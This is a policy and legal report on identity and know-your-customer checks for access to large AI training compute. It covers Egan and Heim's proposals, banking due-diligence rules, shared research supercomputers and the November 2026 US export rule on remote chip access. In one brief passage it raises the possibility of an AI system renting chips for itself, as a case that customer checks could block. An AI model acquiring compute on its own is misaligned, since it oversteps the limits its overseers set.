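# Identity and Know-Your-Customer Checks for Access to Large-Scale AI Training Compute

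## Large training runs, shared supercomputers and customer checks

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a business establishes who a customer is, who controls that customer and what the customer wants the service for, and keeps this information up to date. Banks carry out these checks to make money laundering harder. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government extend the practice to compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Compute providers, the organizations that let others use their chips remotely, would carry out the checks. Many are commercial clouds. Others are shared supercomputing centers, called facilities below, which serve researchers from many institutions and usually let them log in with a university account. No system known to be in operation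 combines this kind of login with a full customer check for AI training.

### What a large training run consists of

To train a model, a developer runs it over a large amount of text or other data and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, a little at each step. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it takes, counted in FLOP. One chip is far too slow for this work, so developers spread it over hundreds or thousands of GPUs, the graphics processors that have become the usual AI chip, and a fast network constantly carries results between them.

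The training of Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released in September 2025, is well documented. *Apertus* (2025), the project's technical report, puts the training of the largest version at 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 6 million GPU-hours and about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A single GPU would have needed nearly 700 years. The team estimates that 4,096 GPUs could realistically do the job in about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. This total is higher because it allows for overheads, while the 6 million figure leaves out failures, downtime and the loading of the model.

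Training runs vary widely in size. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a smaller language model that took about 250,000 GPU-hours and 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, at a cost of about €500,000 assuming €2 per GPU-hour. Apertus used 24 times as many GPU-hours but nearly 120 times as many FLOP, or roughly five times as many FLOP per GPU-hour. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 75 times Apertus. It finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

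Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. The rest has to come from more chips, better chips or better use of them. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. An Epoch AI researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. Data centers have grown too. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Knowing that a customer trained for three months is therefore little help in estimating the compute used without also knowing the number and type of chips.

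### Whose machines they are

Few developers own hardware on this scale, and Egan and Heim judge it impractical for most of them to build and maintain their own data centers. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute from such companies and other cloud providers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

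The main exceptions are laboratories that belong to companies that own the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI divisions presumably work mostly on their parent companies' chips, though Meta has also signed deals to rent. A check at the point of rental would miss a developer that trains on its parent company's chips. Chip owners are also not always the users, and in September 2026 Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses the compute.

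The case for renting is even clearer for a small company that needs thousands of chips for only about a month. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) records that the US start-up Arcee AI trained its Trinity Large model on 2,048 GPUs, in clusters managed by another company, Prime Intellect. The main phase lasted 33 days. The Decoder reported a price of roughly $20 million, about half of Arcee's venture capital. According to Lockwood's notes on the release, that was the total for four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage.

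### Two routes to the chips

A developer that uses a commercial cloud opens an account, signs a contract and pays the provider. Egan and Heim explain that the contract often fixes the total amount of compute in advance, though a customer may also buy more as it goes along. The order generally specifies the kind of cluster and how the chips are connected, and the provider bills for chips by the hour. The provider therefore knows through ordinary business who pays and how much hardware the account used. It may not know which people use the account, because the customer decides which of its employees have access. The customer may also rent the capacity out to someone else.

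To use a public facility, a researcher submits a description of the planned work, and the facility or a research funder decides whether it deserves machine time. An approved project has an allocation, which is a fixed amount of time on the machine, and a principal investigator (PI), who is responsible for the project and invites the other members. NFCS Network+'s *Federated IAM for Compute Services*, a set of slides on the requirements for a national federated compute service in the UK, describes project membership as fluid and controlled by academics. Members may be students, software engineers or collaborators at several institutions. A professor can therefore add someone who works for a different employer, whereas in a company the employer decides who joins a team.

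A program called the scheduler then shares out the machine. Users submit jobs, requesting a number of chips and a length of time for each, and the scheduler starts a job when the chips are free. No facility lets one job hold thousands of chips indefinitely, so a long training run is split into a chain of jobs. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for Apertus on Alps, the CSCS supercomputer, whose main section has 10,752 GPUs. Shortly before a job's time ran out, the scheduler sent a signal, the training program saved its state to disk, and the next job resumed from that state. The scheduler's log for such a run contains a series of jobs under one name, with gaps and restarts, spread over about three months.

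Other scientists were using the same system during the run. Coles and colleagues traced much of the early variation in training speed to unrelated jobs that competed for the shared storage. The Apertus team brought its own software in containers, as users of the machine generally do, and CSCS did not prescribe what went into them. Yet the center's staff knew this run well. They moved extra hardware to it to meet a release deadline, wrote low-level code for one of the model's components and displayed its progress on screens around the office. Apertus was a national flagship project, and the staff would have learned much less about a run that needed less help.

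During the preparations, for example, users launched large-scale web crawling from inside the center, partly to check which websites had opted out of data collection. The traffic looked like an attack to outside internet providers, and their alerts reached CSCS. The center had approved the project and was supporting it, but the crawling still caused a problem that required new procedures and closer monitoring.

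The two routes do not cover every case, and a developer can use both. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about training, treats the developer's own cluster, a commercial cloud and a national supercomputer as possible sources of the compute.

### How banks know their customers

Any customer check on compute is modeled on the checks banks run. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, sets the rules for those checks. Its *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) set out four elements that still apply.

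The bank first identifies the customer. It collects a person's name, date of birth, address and an official identification number, and checks them, for instance against a passport or other sources. This makes it harder to open an account under an invented name or someone else's name. It also lets the bank check the customer's name against sanctions lists.

A real company can still hide the people behind it, so the bank must next identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* gives the purpose as preventing criminals and terrorists from using companies to disguise what they do. Under FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the bank must identify everyone who holds 25% or more of the company, directly or through other companies, and one person who runs it. In FinCEN's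 worked example, a woman called Betty holds 20% of a customer through one firm and 16⅔% through another. She is a beneficial owner because her combined stake of 36⅔% is above the threshold.

This second step is weaker than it sounds because the bank may generally rely on what the company's representative tells it, unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. The rules forbid a company to put forward a nominee or "straw man", but the bank need not investigate the ownership structure itself. A non-profit, such as a private non-profit university, has no owners, so the bank records only the person who controls it.

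The third element is understanding the purpose of the relationship, which the bank uses to build a risk profile of the customer. The purpose of a safe deposit box is obvious, so the bank need only record the type of account. It may ask a riskier customer what activity to expect. FinCEN gives the expected use of wire transfers and the typical number of deposits in a month as examples. The answers give the bank a baseline, so it can recognize that a sudden stream of foreign transfers is unusual for that customer.

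After opening an account, the bank must keep monitoring it, because a customer who seemed harmless at first may later prove to be a risk. The bank must report suspicious transactions and update the customer's file when it learns of a relevant change, but there is no fixed timetable for updates. Since February 2026, a bank may skip the repeat check of beneficial owners when an existing customer opens another account, provided that nothing has called the earlier information into question and the bank's own risk procedures do not require a new check.

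Egan and Heim want to borrow from this system but acknowledge that its record is mixed. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston prompted them to comply. Once banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers began to split their money across days and accounts to stay below the threshold, a practice known as structuring. Egan and Heim expect that a developer could do the same with a training project by cutting it into pieces or spreading it over several providers. The checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance in the US cost $40.7 billion in 2022.

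### What a login establishes

The terms computer systems use for dealing with users only partly overlap with those banks use. In authentication, the user types a password, and perhaps confirms on a phone, and the system accepts the user as the holder of a given account. Authorization determines what that account may do, such as run jobs for a certain project until its allocation runs out. Accounting is the log of what the account used. In the scheme that NFCS Network+ sketches, an accounting entry contains the user, the start and end of the job, its size and the group to charge.

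Authentication is narrower than the bank's first step, because a correct password shows only that the visitor knows it, not that the account belongs to the real person it names. That depends on what somebody checked when the account was created, possibly years earlier and at another institution.

The compute a project is authorized to use can also differ greatly from the compute recorded for its training. For the model's successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports a total allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, while the logged training segments add up to roughly 2 million. The gap isn't suspicious, because the smaller figure omits some training phases, later fine-tuning, evaluation, experiments and reserved time that stood idle. But treating the allocation as the size of the training run would have overstated it by a factor of more than four.

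Research facilities often leave the first of these jobs, authentication, to another organization. In this arrangement, called federated identity, one organization, the identity provider, verifies the user, and others accept its statement. For example, a student who wants to read a journal article on a publisher's website picks her university from a list and signs in on the university's own login page. The publisher then lets her read the article because it trusts the university's statement that she belongs there. It never sees her password and doesn't need to open a file on her.

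Supercomputers can use the same arrangement. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes the plan for a British machine with 5,448 GPUs, before the full system was running. A user would go to a web portal and sign in through their home university's page, which would send back their name, institution and email address. The portal would then find the matching account or create one. This saves the researcher a password. It also means that the university holds the evidence of the researcher's identity, a principal investigator decides whether to admit them to a project, and the facility keeps the record of their jobs.

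Applying bank-style checks to a training run at such a facility would require combining these pieces to establish which real people had access and who was behind them, how much computing they used across all their jobs and perhaps across several machines, and what they used it for.

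## What know-your-customer proposals ask of compute providers

Microsoft suggested customer checks for advanced AI in May 2023, and that October Egan and Heim set out in full how such checks could work. They began from a gap in US export controls. The United States had restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still use the same chips remotely through a data center elsewhere. US cloud providers were not required to identify their customers.

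Chinese customers used the gap to access restricted chips remotely. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a spring 2026 comment in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, accessed two restricted types of Nvidia chip through Amazon's cloud. This came to light only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a larger trade through Southeast Asia, where new data centers supplied computing power to Chinese companies that could not buy the chips.

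Egan and Heim also wanted the US government to know who was training the most capable models, wherever the developer came from, so their check would cover American customers too. They mention in a footnote that requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity could stop an AI system from renting chips for itself.

### Whom the provider would check

Only very large users would face the check. Egan and Heim would set the threshold at about the total FLOP used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were among the leading models of 2023. A provider can work out a customer's total from its billing records. It would flag the customer at 50% and again at 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached the threshold without having passed the check. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases because they think most customers either use far less compute than a leading developer or are clearly above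 the threshold from the start.

A customer's total compute use is only a rough guide to the size of any one model. Developers test and refine a model before the final training run, and Egan and Heim note that total use can be two to four times what that run takes. A customer above the threshold may therefore have trained a model well below it.

The provider would keep a file on each of these customers, much as a bank does. The file would contain the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and list its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners, the provider would record any aliases, the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and the number of an official identity document. It would check these details against government registers. The customer would also explain in broad terms what it wanted the compute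 for. If it planned to rent out some of the capacity, the provider might also look into who would be renting it.

After that, the provider would watch for use that did not fit the customer's file, such as a pattern that looked like training from a customer who had ordered chips to run a finished model. The provider would report high-risk customers to the government. Some warning signs are easy to look up, such as being on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that face special export restrictions. Others require judgment, such as funding of unclear origin, a board with significant ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to or from such a country, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

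Reporting a customer would not automatically end its service. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, providers would need a license to supply compute above the threshold to organizations on the Entity List. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer that broke the rules.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme. It would review the threshold with industry, make spot checks and fine providers that deliberately ignored their duties. Egan and Heim also suggest rewards for whistleblowers. They concede that the unit would at first know less about the technology than the companies it supervised, and might come to depend on them.

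### What became law and what lapsed

Parts of these proposals soon entered US policy. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers who trained certain very large models, with an initial threshold of 10^26 operations. The order also required American developers to report their own large training runs. The department published draft rules in early 2024, and Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of that year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers in spring 2026.

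The export-control part of the idea has since become law in a different form. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to data centers that give Chinese and certain other foreign companies more than a set amount of computing capacity (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Exporters also need records of the checks that the data centers run on their customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule targets one group of customers, whereas Egan and Heim wanted checks on every customer above their threshold.

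### Why rented chips are easier to control than sold ones

Heim and Egan argued for controlling access in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023), a comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency. They compare selling a chip with renting out its computing power, which the industry calls IaaS.

Export officials can decide who first receives a chip, but they have little control over later resales, cannot see how the chip is used, and cannot take it back. A few chips make little difference to a country's abilities, but a buyer can combine many small shipments into one large cluster. A rented chip, however, stays in the provider's building. The provider already meters its use for billing, so it can limit how much computing each customer gets, adjust that limit as circumstances change, and cut the customer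 off at any time.

Because of this flexibility, Heim and Egan advised against banning all Chinese customers, as a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They expected a ban to cost US providers business and to encourage China to develop its own chips or rent from other countries. As long as Chinese developers used American machines, the US government could see how much compute they were buying and tighten the rules if a new generation of models proved dangerous. Until then, Heim and Egan would refuse large amounts of compute only to organizations on the Entity List. The November 2026 rule goes further, since it applies to companies based on where they or their ultimate parents are headquartered.

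Heim and Egan also wanted the Commerce Department to collect figures every six months on the amount of compute that providers had contracted to each region, including amounts below the threshold. A rise in small orders from China could mean that developers were splitting up large projects, or that they were renting chips for minor tasks to free their own for training.

The argument is convincing about the hardware, but it depends on knowing who the customer is. If a shell company holds the account, the provider meters the compute accurately but attributes it to the wrong party. The amount of compute used is a much better guide to a project's size than to its purpose. Cutting off access also comes too late if the customer has already copied the finished model to its own machines.

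### From keeping records to refusing service

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers take on security, record keeping, verification and enforcement. Customer checks are one part of this role.

Providers already do much of the security work by guarding their buildings, running firewalls and keeping each customer's data separate. These measures also help protect AI models from theft. Heim and colleagues judge them good enough against most opportunistic attackers, if customers secure their own systems, but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers.

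The proposals also ask providers to record who used their machines and how much. Providers already have most of this information for billing and fraud prevention, but they would have to organize and keep it. If a model caused harm, investigators could use the records to trace who had trained it. Governments could also use anonymous totals to see which kinds of organization get compute. Providers would not have to report everything they record, and could hold the details until a law or a warrant required them.

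Verification means that the provider checks a customer's claims rather than just recording them. Suppose a developer has to report any training run above a certain size and says that it used its chips for several small models. The provider would compare this statement with the actual pattern of use and flag a mismatch. It might spot-check less risky customers and monitor riskier ones continuously. Heim and colleagues suggest establishing identity with the most thorough checks that banks use, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a customer or its beneficial owner. Such checks would be excessive for ordinary cloud customers but are feasible for the few that can afford to train the largest models.

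Enforcement lets the provider act on what it finds. Before releasing chips to a developer, it could demand proof that the developer had notified the government. It could also slow a suspicious job while someone investigated, or close the account. Heim and colleagues want to keep enforcement separate from verification. A provider may have to cut off a customer because of police intelligence that its own checks could never have produced, and a violation it discovers may call for a fine rather than a loss of access.

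Some of the tasks proposed for compute providers are more practical than others. In 2024 Heim and colleagues considered record keeping and closing accounts highly feasible. They thought providers could probably also verify identities and recognize large training runs from technical measurements. They considered it impossible to check which data went into a model, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code or data.

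### Objections and replies

Customers could avoid the checks by renting from a provider in another country, but Heim and Egan argue that US technology companies own most of the world's large data centers, and that data-protection laws and long-distance connection delays tie some customers to particular regions. They accept that these obstacles will not last forever. American companies might also transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners to escape the rules. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made a similar point to GZERO Media about the 2024 draft rules: "This buys us a few years, but it's not a permanent solution."

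The longer-term solution is international agreement. Egan and Heim would like a body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets global standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues discuss a tougher option, under which the US and its allies would supply advanced chips only to countries that joined the scheme. They warn that this could hurt the American chip industry and would work only while the US and its allies led in chip technology. The trade through Southeast Asia suggests that US rules alone would leave a real gap, since a duty on US cloud companies would not cover a data center there owned by anyone else.

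When a developer trains on its own or a parent company's chips, Egan and Heim suggest that the company might have to monitor itself and keep similar records. Heim and colleagues note that when the developer and the provider are one company, or close partners, both gain from rapid progress and have a reason to file false reports. They propose inspections, whistleblower protections and possibly licenses for providers. These measures would help, but the government would have to do much of the checking that the scheme was meant to leave to an independent provider.

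Some recent work treats this as a problem of market structure. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) includes sample legislation for a cloud market that Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet dominate. A summary in Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* lists customer checks as one of six measures, along with neutrality requirements and structural separation, which keeps a company's cloud business apart from its other businesses. Separation could restore some of the independence that a customer check needs. It is also relevant to Heim and colleagues' concern that new duties could keep small providers out of the market and leave the largest ones more powerful.

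Cost was a concern from the start because banks spend so much on their checks. Heim and Egan point out that banks must deal with every customer, while a compute provider would have very few to check at a threshold of 10^26 operations. By their estimate, a training run of that size would need at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at the prices of the time. Anyone who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider, so its staff would notice an order for 48,000 long before training began.

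Heim and Egan argue that voluntary investigation of customers who spend this much, which cloud companies might say they already do, is not enough, because companies tend to do only what the law requires and the government does not learn what they know informally. Most of the industry's opposition was to a broader requirement. The Record covered a report, co-led by Amazon, that criticized the Biden administration's plan to make cloud providers collect users' personal information to stop hackers. The 2024 draft rules included such a duty for all foreign customers, however little compute they used, so the argument that checks would be rare and therefore cheap does not apply to such a plan.

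Commercial confidentiality is harder to deal with. Developers guard their code and data, and some cloud services use hardware that prevents even the provider from looking inside a customer's job. Egan and Heim would therefore rely on what the provider knows from the order and the bill. Issues in Science and Technology compares this to banking, where customer checks do not amount to surveillance of people's finances. The comparison slightly understates how much banks monitor their customers, because they must report suspicious transactions. Relying on billing data protects the customer's secrets but limits the provider's ability to check the customer's stated purpose.

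Another question is which government should receive information about foreign customers. European courts have twice struck down agreements on transferring personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Heim and colleagues suggest that a US provider could report a European customer to the authorities in that customer's country, which might then share some of the information with the US government. They also argue that privacy law is less of an obstacle because it mainly protects individuals, while the customers are large companies. However, the customer records that Egan and Heim propose would include individuals' home addresses and birth dates.

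Finally, any fixed threshold will become outdated. As training methods improve, a model that once required 10^26 operations may later need far less compute and fall well below the threshold. Growing budgets, meanwhile, bring more developers above it. Egan and Heim would review the threshold regularly. They would lower it if training became more efficient and might raise it if society became better at handling the risks. They accept that some dangerous models, including specialized ones for chemistry or biology, need so little compute that no sensible threshold would cover them.

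Heim and colleagues would address the aging threshold by adding other criteria, such as the type of training data or the model's design. A biology model could then attract attention at a smaller size. But confidentiality generally prevents providers from seeing these details, so the criteria would be hard to apply.

### When the provider is a public research facility

These proposals assume a commercial cloud. Egan and Heim define a compute provider broadly enough to include a public supercomputing center, but their scheme relies on sales negotiations, contracts and bills.

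In some ways a facility is better placed than a cloud provider, because someone has already reviewed the planned work and the allocation caps what the project may use. But it is hard to say whether the customer is the professor who applied, the university that employs her or the public body that paid for the time. A search for beneficial owners would reveal little about the students and outside collaborators who log in. A facility would need to check those people individually, which weakens the argument that privacy law matters less because the customers are companies.

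Egan and Heim's warning signs would also need adjustment. One is a director or senior manager who is currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern. This may be unusual in an American start-up, but international collaboration is normal in academic research, so a facility that applied the same test to its project leaders could expect many false alarms.

The size of the training run matters most. The run for the largest version of Apertus was about one-fifteenth of the 10^26 threshold, too small to trigger even the 50% warning. To check runs of this size, a government would have to set a much lower threshold for public facilities. It would then have many more projects to examine and could no longer count on the checks being rare and cheap.

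## What the law requires at the end of 2026

No US law known to be in force at the end of 2026 requires compute providers to identify every customer that trains a large model. The export-control rule of 19 November 2026 comes closest, because it makes the supply of advanced chips to data centers abroad depend partly on what the operators know about their customers.

### From identity checks to conditions on chip exports

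The general check goes back to Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021. The order was a response to foreign hackers who rented American servers, often under false names, and moved on before investigators could trace them. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records on them. Its definition of a cloud service included free and trial offerings, so it may have covered a university machine that foreign researchers used without paying.

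The draft rules of January 2024 combined customer identity checks with the reports on large training runs that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had called for. US providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, identify the beneficial owners of corporate customers, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

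No final version of these rules is known to have been published. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the instruction behind the training reports but left the 2021 order in place. Commerce could therefore still finalize the identity-check rules, but the draft is not binding until it does.

Export controls developed separately. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies and small orders, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the rule took some limited steps toward restricting cloud access. BIS, the export-control agency, announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

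Some chip exports to China now require customer checks. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review license applications for certain chips. One condition in the Federal Register text is that the recipient will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data center with approved chips therefore has to check its own users to make sure that, for example, a Chinese military supplier does not log in.

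### What triggers a license under the November rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers the opposite situation, in which the chips are outside China and the customer is Chinese. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, but its controls apply to ordinary AI chips and the servers that contain them.

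A supplier needs a license if it knows that the hardware is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing capacity to or for a restricted-country company. A restricted-country company is one that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore a restricted-country company, even if it does all its business in Singapore. The embargoed countries include Russia, Iran and about 20 others. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China.

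The license requirement can also arise long after the sale. Suppose a data center in Japan buys 2,000 chips for Japanese customers and later rents 800 of them to that Singapore subsidiary. No hardware has moved, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs its approval. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. It also covers data centers that American companies run abroad.

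On the National Law Review's reading, the rule's text does not cover compute rented from a data center in the United States. Export law defines a transfer within a country as one within a *foreign* country, and chips installed in the United States have not left it. This is strange for a rule about remote access, since a Chinese company can log in to a data center in Virginia as easily as one in Japan. The 2024 draft rules would have covered American providers of this compute.

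BIS will decide applications case by case. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that direct sales to restricted-country companies mostly face a presumption of denial, so the rule treats renting chips more leniently than buying them. This fits Heim and Egan's 2023 argument that rented chips are easier to control.

The rule also requires a license to send the same kinds of hardware to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use it. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. A public university in Singapore or Brazil has no such parent, so it would need a license for a new machine even if only local researchers used it.

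### How many chips the threshold represents

BIS requires a license when restricted-country access exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP, which is BIS's measure of its speed, is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

The National Law Review translates this into hardware:

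| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia lists the H100's peak as about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832. The 16-bit peak, 989 trillion, yields a slightly lower 15,824 because of rounding, which raises the count by one chip, to 759.

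Isambard-AI, the British research machine described earlier, has 5,448 GPUs of the H100's generation. If each has the H100's rating, the whole machine has about 86 million TPP, and about 14% of it would be enough to reach the threshold. About 7% of the main section of Alps, the Swiss machine that trained Apertus, would also be enough. The 4,096 GPUs that the Apertus team planned around total about 65 million TPP, more than five times the threshold.

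The abandoned Diffusion Rule had a low-volume exception that let a buyer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, an amount the White House described at the time as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The new limit is less than half that, though the two are not quite comparable because the old one counted chips shipped in a year and the new one counts the capacity customers can access.

TPP measures speed, so a company reaches the threshold by having enough chips at once, regardless of how long it uses them. A restricted-country company with 700 H100s could train on them for a year without reaching the threshold. The same threshold applies to training a model and running a finished one, apart from the exception for recommender systems discussed below.

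It is less clear how a limit on "access" applies to a shared supercomputer. A project might be allowed to run jobs on the entire machine, but have an allocation that would last only a few hours at that scale, and in practice use 50 chips at a time. Its access could mean the largest job the scheduler would accept, the largest job the project ran, or some average of its use. A commercial contract for a fixed number of chips avoids this problem.

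Separate sites count together if they are "linked". The definition covers facilities whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole". The link may be purely digital. Two linked sites that each gave a Chinese company 400 H100s would together exceed the limit, at about 12.7 million TPP, though neither would alone.

For research facilities, a common login alone probably would not create such a link, because two supercomputers that accept the same university accounts may share nothing else. A national service that moved jobs and data between its machines would be much closer to the definition. Facilities designing such a service would have to consider this, at least if they expect restricted-country users.

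Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also notes that it is unclear whether the rule requires an operator to add up the access it gives to different restricted-country customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, the operator would exceed the threshold if it applies to the whole data center, but not if it applies to each customer separately. Katten recommends tracking compute for each group of related customers. A cautious operator would also track the combined total.

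### What the supplier and the data center have to know

BIS includes indirect service because a restriction on restricted-country customers would be easy to avoid if it depended only on the name on the contract. According to the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, the requirement also applies when the supplier has reason to know that the data center serves an unrestricted customer that is "training SI [super intelligence] models for" a restricted-country company, takes part in training for one, or provides one with models.

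The rule would therefore cover a data center in Norway that rents 1,000 H100s to a British start-up building a model for a Chinese carmaker. To know that the rule applies, the operator would have to find out what the start-up is working on and who is paying for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects that operators may have to change their contracts, because existing ones may not entitle them to this information.

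The rule depends on the supplier's "knowledge", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS has long published know-your-customer guidance for exporters, but this guidance is much less demanding than a bank's procedure. An exporter that sees no warning signs generally does not have to verify what its customer says, but it must not deliberately avoid learning the truth.

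The November rule changes this for data centers. The supplier must obtain information on the data center's own customer checks and be able to produce it. Those checks must cover whether persons in a restricted country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. If the data center refuses or is "unable to provide" enough information, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must either resolve the doubt before shipping or get a license.

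This makes the chip seller responsible for checking that the data center knows its customers. A data center that keeps no customer files may be unable to buy chips, even though BIS has never ordered it to keep any. That threat is serious for an operator that regularly needs new hardware, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

The required check mainly covers connections to restricted countries, so it is much narrower than the one Egan and Heim proposed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) does describe one continuing duty: a supplier that ships without a license must tell the recipient that a later change to a restricted use would require a license.

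A public facility could have trouble answering the ownership question. It usually knows which university a user belongs to, but it may have no information about a small company that joins a project as a partner. The presumption applies whether the facility refuses to answer or is unable to, so a lack of information could delay its next delivery of chips. It is hard to predict how far a supplier would press a national research center on this.

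### Services that already exist and the recommender exception

Many data centers were already serving Chinese companies when the rule appeared. Under a separate provision, those that already provide a "significant volume of compute power" and want to continue must obtain a license within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An application still pending on that date is not enough.

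The provision is poorly drafted. It does not define "significant", though WilmerHale thinks BIS probably means the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the license would lift. The main restriction applies to exports and transfers, and a data center that keeps serving an existing customer may be doing neither. The reference to *future* restrictions suggests that the practical penalty is losing access to later generations of chips.

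BIS also claims that some of these services were already illegal. A rule from October 2023 requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now says the rule has always covered cases in which such an entity bought the chips through someone else, or used more than 50% of a data center's compute remotely. BIS encourages companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable", and Katten advises companies to talk to a lawyer before reporting a violation.

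This older test depends on a customer's share of the data center, so it can apply well below the new threshold. For example, a Chinese company that uses 200 of the 300 advanced chips in a small data center is the site's main user, even though its share totals only about 3 million TPP if the chips are H100s. At a large public supercomputer, no single outside customer is likely to use more than half the machine.

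The November rule makes an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which companies such as online shops and social media platforms use to rank or suggest products and content. BIS considers these systems less of a security threat. The system must be designed and used only for this purpose, and anything that generates text, images, software or other new content does not qualify. The supplier must send BIS a report that names the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks performed.

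Relying on the exception requires establishing what the customer is running, which is much harder than establishing who the customer is. A social media company might use the same rented chips to rank videos in the morning and train a chatbot in the afternoon. The exception would then no longer apply, but the invoice could look the same.

Katten also found that the rule exempts operators serving recommender systems, but its preamble says they may continue for 90 days and then need a license. Katten recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

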